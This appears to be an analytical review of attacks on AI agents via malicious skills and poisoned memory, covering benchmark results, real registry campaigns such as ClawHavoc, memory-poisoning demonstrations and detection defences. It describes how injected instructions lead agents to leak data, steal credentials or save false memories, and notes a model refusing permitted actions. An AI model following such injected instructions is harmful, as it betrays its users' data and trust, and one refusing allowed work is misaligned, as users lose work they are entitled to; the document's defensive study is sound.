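What a malicious skill can do depends on the product. Anthropic's developer platform runs skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, while Claude Code runs them with the user's own privileges unless the user turns on isolation. In Claude's web interface, a limit on network traffic stopped the backup script from uploading the presentation, but Schmotz and colleagues then leaked a password from it another way.

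The format has an optional field for listing the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require software to enforce it. Claude Code uses the field when it authorises tool calls, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it. A user who relies on the list may therefore have no protection when running an agent built with the SDK.

### Results from Skill-Inject

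Skill-Inject, published in February 2026, measures how often agents carry out harmful instructions in skills. It uses 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning and payments. Its 30 obvious injections, such as instructions to delete all the user's files, are ones an agent should always refuse. Another 41 are contextual, meaning that they are legitimate in some settings and harmful in others. Pairing the injections with user tasks gave 202 test cases, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

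The agents ran in isolated containers, and an LLM judge checked their output, files and shell commands for signs of the injected action. For the contextual cases, the system prompt contained either no policy on the action or one that allowed or prohibited it. Following the injected step is correct if the policy allows the action and a security failure if the policy prohibits it.

The table shows how often agents carried out the injected step when it was plain text in the body of the skill.

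| Model | Obvious harm | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, allowed | Contextual, prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
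| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |

With no policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out a larger share of the obvious injections than of the contextual ones. Agents usually still finished the user's own task, so a user would often see a finished document and no sign of trouble. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, completed 93.5 per cent of tasks in the contextual tests with no policy.

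An ideal agent would carry out every action the policy allows and none that it prohibits. None of the models came close. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the largest difference between the two rates, at 29.5 percentage points, but it still carried out 45 per cent of the prohibited actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely carried out prohibited actions, but it carried out even fewer of the allowed ones. In a published example, it dismissed the policy itself as part of the attack. Its low attack rate therefore reflects a general tendency to refuse these actions more than an ability to apply the policy.

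The paper's abstract gives a figure of "up to 80%", but the only rates that high in the table above are for permitted actions, which do not count as attacks. The highest other rate is 68.3 per cent. The paper's text gives 79 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash with no policy, but its full table gives 67.6 per cent. The percentages also come from slightly larger sets of 82 obvious and 139 contextual cases.

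Repeated attempts can raise the success rate. When the researchers varied the skill, the user's task and the position of the injected line over five runs, 83.3 per cent of the obvious injections worked at least once on Gemini 3 Flash. *SkillSecurer* (2026) gives the benchmark's results as 7 to 17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 57 to 83 per cent for Gemini models. These ranges seem to combine single attempts under a prohibition with the best of several attempts.

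An injection's position in the file mattered more than the user's task. With each injection placed at five different lines, 66.7 per cent worked at least once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every attempt had an independent 46.3 per cent chance of success, about 96 per cent (1 − 0.537⁵) would be expected to work at least once. The two percentages come from tests on different sets of injections, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model consistently resists some injections and follows others.

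Moving the harmful action from the text into a script raised the success rate from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for contextual injections and from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for obvious ones. The agent often ran the script without reading it.

Skill-Inject added a sentence to the description as well as the body, which raised the average for three models from 46.8 to 64.5 per cent with no policy, and from 26.1 to 43.7 per cent under a prohibition. The October 2025 test found no difference between injecting in the description and injecting in the body. The two results are compatible because Skill-Inject used both places at once.

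### Harm that depends on context

Suppose a skill for writing presentations includes a step that saves a copy of each finished file to a central backup server. The step protects people's work if their company runs the server, but steals every presentation the agent edits if the server belongs to a stranger. Whether the step is malicious depends on who owns the server, what the files contain and what the company allows. None of these facts is in the skill, so someone could read every line carefully and still not know whether to remove the step.

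A written policy helps only if it settles the fact that the agent's decision depends on. In the example Schmotz and colleagues give, the policy allowing the backup names the server's address, while the policy prohibiting it refers only to transfers to "unapproved destinations". An agent would have to work out that the server is unapproved, even though the skill presents it as the organisation's own. Both policies also open with a statement that some actions may seem ambiguous but are necessary, which may have weakened the prohibition. A clearer prohibition might therefore have worked better than the results in the table.

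The invented alert-triage example has the same difficulty. A step to close alerts from host X during the weekly maintenance period could be sensible or dangerous, depending on whether the period exists and who can schedule work in it. A stranger reviewing skills for a public marketplace could not check this the way an analyst at the company could.

### Results from SkillSafetyBench

The models tested in *Skill-Inject* date from 2025, and each ran only in its own company's agent software. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models and ran two of them in more than one agent. It has 155 attack cases built on 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in the skill or in files that come with it, such as scripts, configuration files, reference documents and stored memories.

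Each case has its own program that checks for a specific trace of the unsafe action, such as leaked text in the final document. These fixed checks are easier to reproduce than an LLM judge's verdicts, but they can miss harm that leaves a different trace.

| Agent software | Model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
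| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in 78 cases in Codex and 52 in Claude Code, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With MiniMax-M2.7, the two agents differed by one case. The agent software can therefore change a model's vulnerability considerably, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Jin and colleagues traced a sample of successful attacks and found that Codex more often went wrong early, when it accepted a harmful instruction, and Claude Code later, when it carried out the work or wrote the result.

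Attacks that relied on misleading context, such as false examples or references, succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time on average, while those that required the agent to run tampered programs or tools succeeded 19.2 per cent of the time. The agents seem more cautious about running unfamiliar code than about believing what they read. However, when they ran a script in Skill-Inject, they often had not looked inside it first.

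Jin and colleagues reran 60 cases using Codex with GPT-5.4 to measure how the attacks affected the user's tasks. The agent completed 50.0 per cent of the original tasks and 31.7 per cent under attack. Some of the unsafe actions could have been ordinary mistakes on hard tasks, but task failure does not explain all of them, because some attacks succeeded in runs where the agent also completed the user's task.

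### How wording affects which skill an agent uses

The two benchmarks give the agent the malicious skill directly. In practice, someone has to find it among thousands of others, and the agent has to choose it. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, studied both steps with 100 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. They changed only the wording of SKILL.md, not what the skill could do.

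For the search step, an automatic procedure added up to 20 tokens to each skill to make its embedding more similar to that of a search term such as "travel". With an embedding model from OpenAI, the added text improved the skill's score in 86 per cent of cases. The altered skill ranked in the top three 56 per cent of the time and in the top ten 80 per cent of the time when compared with the 20 leading skills in its category. If the added text had no effect, these figures would be about 15 and 50 per cent.

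The procedure needed feedback from the target embedding model. Text tuned on a different model still raised most scores, but the altered skills reached the top three only 14 to 18 per cent of the time and the top ten about 50 per cent of the time, roughly the rates expected by chance. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which model a registry uses.

A registry can also count popularity. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking as

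*S* = *S*ₗₑₓ + *S*ᵥₑ꜀ + 0.08 log(1 + *d*)

*S*ₗₑₓ measures matching words, *S*ᵥₑ꜀ measures the similarity of the embeddings, and *d* is the number of downloads. The logarithm limits the advantage of popular skills. With natural logarithms, the last term adds 0.51 to the score of an average skill with 579 downloads, and 0.85 to the score of the most popular skill in the sample, which has about seventy times as many downloads (41,665).

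Altered skills with average downloads won 74 per cent of comparisons under this formula. Those with no downloads won 94 per cent against newly published skills at launch, but only 40 per cent an hour later, presumably because the new skills had gained downloads by then.

For the choice step, the Hermes agent saw two skills that did the same job. One had an extra sentence in its description that exaggerated its abilities, urged the agent to use it, or called it well maintained or trustworthy. Over 2,000 trials with each of four models, including GPT-5, the agent chose the skill with the extra sentence 77.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

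Wording had its greatest possible influence in this test because the two skills were otherwise identical. A competing skill that suited the task better might still be selected. *Surviving the Router (2026)* tests retrieval and execution in one benchmark, where a poisoned skill must be retrieved from a pool of about 80,000 before an agent can carry out its instructions.

### The comparison with ordinary software

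When Cherny reported the ransomware test, Anthropic replied that Claude asks users before it runs a skill and warns them that it may use the skill's code and instructions. The company added that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." On this view, installing a skill is like installing any other program, and a user's decision to install a malicious one is not a flaw in the skill format.

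The comparison is largely sound for scripts. Any program can download and run another program with its user's privileges, so the ransomware test would also work with an ordinary malicious application. Attackers have long used lookalike names and hijacked accounts to spread harmful packages through software registries such as npm and PyPI. Cherny also accepts that skills need to run code, but she objects that the approval screens show only part of what will run, which can give users false confidence.

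The comparison is weaker for written instructions, because a program follows fixed rules, whereas the effect of a sentence in a skill depends on the model that reads it. In Skill-Inject, the same contextual injections succeeded 8.6 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67.6 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. A user who tests a skill with one model and sees no harm has therefore learned little about how it will behave with another.

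Software platforms can also limit a program to the access it declares. Li and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024. Each plugin ran on its provider's servers and had to list its operations and pass a review before publication. Skills do not have to list the access they need, and the major marketplaces require no security review. Skill names are not tied to a publisher either, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one, as ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out.

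The person at risk may not have chosen the skill. A company can install skills for everyone in the organisation, and Claude Code also loads skills from a folder inside a project, which may have been added by whoever prepared the project. Even when users choose their skills, the agent decides which one to open for a given task, based on a description the skill's author wrote.

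## Poisoned memories and malicious skills found in use

Laboratory tests measure how often attempted attacks succeed, but not how often people attempt them. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes researchers' demonstrations on live products, surveys of public skills, and attacks by real adversaries. A demonstration shows that a product was vulnerable at the time, and a survey shows how many skills contain something risky or malicious, but neither shows that a user was harmed.

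Many of the figures come from companies that sell security products: Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Radware, Snyk, Koi, Antiy, ESET, Zenity and AIR. They benefit if the threat looks large, although some published enough detail for others to check their findings. Asterisks mark these companies' figures in the tables below.

### Memory attacks on live products

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a September 2024 post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, described a lasting leak from the ChatGPT app for Mac. The user opened a web page containing the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT saved one of them to memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT put the user's messages and its own replies into the address of an invisible image, and the app sent them to the researcher's server when it tried to load the image.

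When the researcher first reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. It released a fix in September, after the researcher demonstrated the data leak. The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but a web page could still write to memory. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, instructions in a shared file entered ChatGPT's memory and made it leak data before answering each question.

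In February 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed a similar weakness in Google's Gemini, which generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. The researcher got around this with what Dash and colleagues call a conditional command. After the user's next ordinary reply, Gemini saved a false entry saying that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

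Google rated the likelihood and impact of this attack as low. The attack requires the user to open a malicious document and keep chatting about it, and Gemini shows a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. The researcher replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel assistant it had built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for creating agents. Hidden text on a web page inserted the attacker's instructions into the summary that the agent wrote at the end of the session. Bedrock adds these summaries to the system instructions of later sessions and can keep them for up to a year. When the user returned several days later to book another trip, the agent made the booking and silently sent the details to an outside server.

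Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional protections off, and it states that the attack does not exploit a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that turning on its prompt-attack filter provides effective protection. The test shows what can happen to an unprotected agent, but it does not measure how many Bedrock agents in use are vulnerable. As in the ChatGPT and Gemini demonstrations, the researchers attacked only their own set-up.

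### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported the first large set of attempts to poison AI memory outside research. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some messages added passages of marketing copy. Because the command arrives in the user's own message, the assistant has less reason to distrust it than a command in a document.

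Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the 31 companies was a security vendor. Companies can create the buttons with free code and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to appear more often in AI answers. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and search-ranking manipulation.

These links are evidence only of attempts, because Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The report's examples of harm, such as a company that signs a multimillion-dollar contract because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. But the count of 31 companies covers only links in email,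 so it probably misses many buttons on websites.

Microsoft's report identifies no one who lost money or data. Such a loss would be hard to recognise, because a user who gets a biased recommendation may not connect it with a button they clicked weeks earlier. As late as November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) presented memory poisoning mainly as a danger that researchers were warning about.

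### Weak skills and malicious skills

There is much more evidence of real attacks through skills than through memory, but the most widely quoted figures count vulnerable skills rather than attacks. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, very short files and dead links, they scanned the remaining 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of them (26.1 per cent).

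The researchers counted a skill as vulnerable if it showed deliberate malice, careless programming, or any pattern that could enable harm, even if its only fault was not specifying the version of an outside package. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, at 67.4 per cent, partly because their legitimate work involves the same actions as an attack. Only 5.2 per cent of all skills had a pattern that the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

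Yi Liu, the first author, then took part in a study of malice itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. They narrowed these down in stages:

1. A scan of the code and instructions found 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container holding fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously.
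3. Two researchers examined the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

One attacker had produced 54.1 per cent of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, mostly by using a template to imitate known brands. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16 per cent of the collection, compared with the 26.1 per cent in the earlier survey. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan, and the tests could have missed a skill that acts only after the 60-second limit or in response to a particular request. Ten times as many malicious skills would still make up only 1.6 per cent of the collection.

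Other surveys show a similar gap:

- Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, report an audit by Snyk, mostly of skills on ClawHub.
- *MalSkills* (2026) scanned a set of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, then checked every alert by hand.
- Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, give ClawHub's own automated verdicts. The team comes from the foundation that runs the registry and from NVIDIA, which makes one of its scanners.
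- Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports figures from ESET, an antivirus company.

| Source | Date | Skills examined | Suspicious or weak | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 | 26.1% | Not measured |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues* | February 2026 | 3,984 | 13.4% | 1.9% |
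| *MalSkills* | March 2026 | About 150,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | May 2026 | 67,453 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| ESET, in Palmer* | First half of 2026 | 900,000 | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The share of suspicious skills varies almost a hundredfold between surveys because each one defines "suspicious" differently. The malicious share varies much less. Snyk's higher figure comes from early February 2026, when a large attack on ClawHub was under way.

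A skill can give attackers an opportunity without being malicious itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that downloads new instructions for itself every time it runs. This is a serious weakness even if Moltbook's operator never abuses it, because whoever controls the server could redirect every agent that has the skill.

ClawHub's "suspicious" and "malicious" labels also seem to describe different problems rather than degrees of the same one. NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions and excessive access, flagged 75.3 per cent of the suspicious skills but only 6.8 per cent of the malicious ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8 per cent of the malicious ones.

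False alarms widen the gap. Suppose 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of them but flags 5 per cent of harmless skills. It finds 27 malicious skills and raises about 500 false alarms, so only about one alert in 20 is correct. Real scanners can do far worse. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), one flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, comparing each skill with the documentation and code of its project to check whether the alerts made sense. Only 15 cases, or 0.52 per cent, remained suspicious. This is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills, although the paper's abstract could suggest otherwise. It may also be too low, because an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project. The check excluded ClawHub, whose skills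 have no linked project to compare them with.

The word "malicious" needs to be read carefully in these reports. A Snyk announcement cited by Holzbauer and colleagues has "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its title, but 1,467 is the audit's count of skills with an issue below the critical level. The audit lists 76 confirmed malicious skills.

### The ClawHub campaign

The largest documented attack took place in early 2026 on ClawHub, a new skill registry. ClawHub grew from under 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

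Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills listed around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools, automatic updaters and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own software. Their instructions told the user or agent to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Unit 42, the antivirus company Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the registry were distributing this malware.

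Later reports gave a much larger number. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* found that at least 1,184 malicious skills had appeared on ClawHub at some point. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* dates that count to 5 February. The main counts for ClawHub measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | Skills examined | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
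| About 1 February | Koi* | 341 | 2,857 | Skills listed during the audit |
| 3 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues* | 76 | 3,984 | Alerts that researchers had confirmed by hand |
| 5 February | Antiy* | 1,184 | Not given | Every malicious skill that had ever appeared, including removed ones |
| 16 February | Koi* | 824 | Over 10,700 | Koi's updated total |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | Skills still listed that the registry's automated review rated malicious |

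Koi's count of 341 and Antiy's count of 1,184 differ mainly because Koi counted the skills it could see on the registry, while Antiy also included those that ClawHub had already taken down. New uploads in the days between the two counts may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because Antiy's total is also higher than Koi's figure from eleven days later.

Copies also inflate the totals. One account had uploaded 677 of the skills in Antiy's count, almost twice as many as Koi first found on the whole registry. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts each copy separately when attackers republish the same skill under new names or accounts. Snyk also says its 76 confirmed cases are an undercount, because its team did not have time to review every alert.

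The share of skills found to be malicious also depends on the criteria used. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, found 49 (about 2 per cent) that were likely to be malicious. Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate by the antivirus company Bitdefender, that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed carried malicious payloads.

The share of malicious skills in the registry fell from 12 per cent in Koi's first audit to 0.3 per cent in May. ClawHub had removed many malicious skills by then, but the registry had also grown more than twentyfold and the two counts used different methods, so the fall does not measure how well the removals worked.

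Most of the attacks were simpler than those in the laboratory. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 per cent relied on a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did. The paper describes most of them as ordinary software supply-chain attacks in a new format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code in all 76 of their confirmed cases and prompt injection in 91 per cent. The findings are compatible because an instruction to install a fake prerequisite can itself count as prompt injection.

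The subtler attacks in Skill-Inject, where one plausible sentence misdirects the agent, seem to be rare among confirmed cases. They are much harder to confirm because they may involve no malware.

Some widely cited incidents are weaker evidence of attacks through skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues include ransomware delivery among real-world incidents, but their source is Cherny's test in a closed environment. They also include the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe in their earlier survey as using Claude Code with malicious Model Context Protocol servers, not skills.

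### Installs and victims

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign Zenity had found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies had gathered enough downloads, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and send them out.

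One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's headline links this number to victims, but Zenity could not say how many people the attack had affected, and several steps separate an install from a theft:

- The figure adds up all installs of several related skills, so one person with three computers, or an automated system that reinstalls a skill every day, counts many times.
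- Some installs came before the skills turned malicious, and those copies became dangerous only if they later received the new version.
- The agent had to open the skill and follow the instructions, on a computer that held credentials worth stealing.
- Attackers can inflate download counts to make a skill look popular, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

The number of victims could therefore be a small fraction of 1.7 million, but it is unlikely to be zero. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users had to delete the copies already on their computers themselves.

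Holzbauer and colleagues found another way attackers could reach existing users. Some registries only link to skills stored elsewhere, and the owners of seven projects hosting such skills had abandoned their account names. Anyone who registered those names could have replaced the projects' 121 skills. The most popular had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The researchers reserved the names themselves to prevent an attack, and there are no known victims.

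A test in June 2026 suggests how far one skill can spread. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR published a skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner that AIR tried rated it safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It was harmless by design and collected only email addresses. The count comes from AIR alone, but if it is based on agents that ran the skill, it reflects the number of potential victims better than a registry's install total would.

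## Defences that recognise malicious text

The most direct defence against injected text is to check each document, email or web page before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on the attacks in MPBench, their memory-poisoning benchmark. PIGuard is a small classifier that labels a text as safe or as an injection. DataFilter and CommandSans try to remove instructions from a text. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose LLM to check whether a text contains an injection.

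The table separates attacks with a visible pattern, such as a command to save something, from fact-like attacks, which look like ordinary statements or records of past work. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags.

| Detector | Parameters | All attacks caught | False alarms | Visible pattern caught | Fact-like caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 86 million | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
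| DataFilter | 8 billion | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 86 million | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 279 million | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 70 billion | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor had the best balance but missed more than half of the fact-like attacks.

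Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining on memory-poisoning examples made no meaningful difference, but the two smaller detectors improved. PIGuard caught far more fact-like attacks and CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms, while PromptArmor got slightly worse. After retraining, all three caught between 42 and 47 per cent of fact-like attacks, even though PromptArmor's model is about 800 times the size of PIGuard's. The text itself may therefore lack the information needed to detect these attacks. For example, an email saying that host X undergoes maintenance every night contains nothing that shows whether the claim is true.

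### Few attacks among many harmless texts

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 texts, of which 100 are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100, but it would also flag 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless texts, or 999. That makes about 1,067 flags, of which only one in 16 is right. In general, the share of flags that are right (precision) is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of texts that are poisoned, *t* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, *f* matters much more than *t*. A detector that caught all 100 attacks with the same false-alarm rate would still be right in only one flag out of 11.

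The size of this problem is uncertain. PromptArmor's 1 per cent false-alarm rate probably means three texts out of 300, because the published rates are all multiples of one in 300. The true rate could then be from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, which would give between 270 and 3,000 flags in the example. False alarms matter less if a flag only stops the agent from saving anything from that text, because the agent can still answer the user's question.

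A newer model did much better on easier attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues had open-weight models scan documents containing one of 20 fixed attack templates. Gemma-4-26B flagged at least 99.9 per cent of them and no harmless documents. It also located the attack in 95.5 to 98.5 per cent of cases, so software could cut out the passage and keep the rest of the document. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, flagged only 68 to 86 per cent. Every template was a recognisable instruction, and the researchers did not adapt them to the scanner. These results should therefore be compared with PromptArmor's 84 per cent on visible patterns, not its 42.5 per cent on fact-like attacks.

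### Warnings and markers in the prompt

A developer can also tell the agent's own model to distrust outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this against their sleeper attack, in which a document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. They compared four versions:

- A basic warning at the end of the system prompt told the model not to update memory from outside content unless the user confirmed it.
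- An automatic search produced an optimised prompt. It tried out candidate instructions, showed a second model the cases where they failed, and had that model write better ones.
- Marking put labels at the beginning and end of each document, followed by a reminder that the content was untrusted.
- The last version combined marking with the basic warning.

The optimised prompt is just under 2,000 characters long. Its main rule is that the model may save something only if the user's own typed message asks for it.

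The table shows how often the model saved a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. The first figure in each cell is for the original attack, and the second is for an attack that the researchers adapted to the defended prompts.

| Model | No defence | Basic warning | Optimised prompt | Marking | Marking and basic warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 → 93.2% | 0.0 → 2.6% | 69.6 → 84.0% | 16.0 → 26.4% |
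| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 → 90.4% | 1.2 → 15.2% | 4.6 → 4.8% | 1.8 → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 → 6.6% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 → 98.8% | 6.2 → 64.6% | 4.8 → 3.2% | 3.4 → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 → 96.6% | 0.4 → 25.2% | 78.8 → 67.4% | 68.2 → 56.4% |

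A defence that works on one model can fail on another. The basic warning stopped every attack on Gemini but had little effect on the GPT models. Against the adapted attack, the optimised prompt protected GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek best, but marking worked better than the optimised prompt on GPT-5.5 and Kimi. The researchers did not test the two together, a combination that might have protected more models.

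The first figures for the optimised prompt are probably too favourable, because the second stage of the search trained the prompt on the same attack. The adapted attack is a fairer test. It raised GPT-5.5's rate from 1.2 to 15.2 per cent and Kimi's from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. SENTINEL's guard against forged reasoning had the same weakness.

The adapted attack did worse than the original in several cells of the table, so it is not the strongest possible attack either. In a further test with other versions of it, Kimi saved 3 to 61 per cent of the false memories despite marking, and GPT-5.5 saved 3 to 8 per cent. The table therefore overstates how well marking protects Kimi.

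The two system-prompt defences did not stop the assistants from saving what users asked them to. Each model called its memory tool for at least 98.6 per cent of 70 direct requests to remember something, and 87 to 100 per cent of the saved entries matched the request. These requests came without a document, so the test does not measure how much useful information an assistant loses when it stops saving things from documents without being asked.

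### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state can differ when it has just read an injection, even if its output looks normal. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for this difference. In its simplest form, it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the model's internal state at one layer, *w* and *b* are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the model has just read an injection. The model already computes *h*, so running a probe adds very little computation.

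Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at a given threshold.

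Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models to separate documents containing a memory attack from harmless ones. The best single-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, but the training set contained only 125 different documents.

These probes did not transfer directly between models. With two models' internal states reduced to a shared set of coordinates, a probe trained on one model scored 0.48 to 0.54 on the other, which is no better than guessing. Using the rotation that best aligned the two sets of states instead raised the score to 0.74 to 0.85. Probes of the same kind scored 0.77 to 0.88 on the model they were trained on, so most of the signal transferred. Finding the rotation requires both models' internal states, which outsiders cannot get for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

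A small open model can instead read the closed model's transcript. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B and applied a probe to Qwen3-8B's internal states. This probe did about as well as each model's own probe.

The main experiment used the AgentDojo benchmark to test probes on eight open models, ranging in size from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from their training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same test results to pick the best layer for each model.

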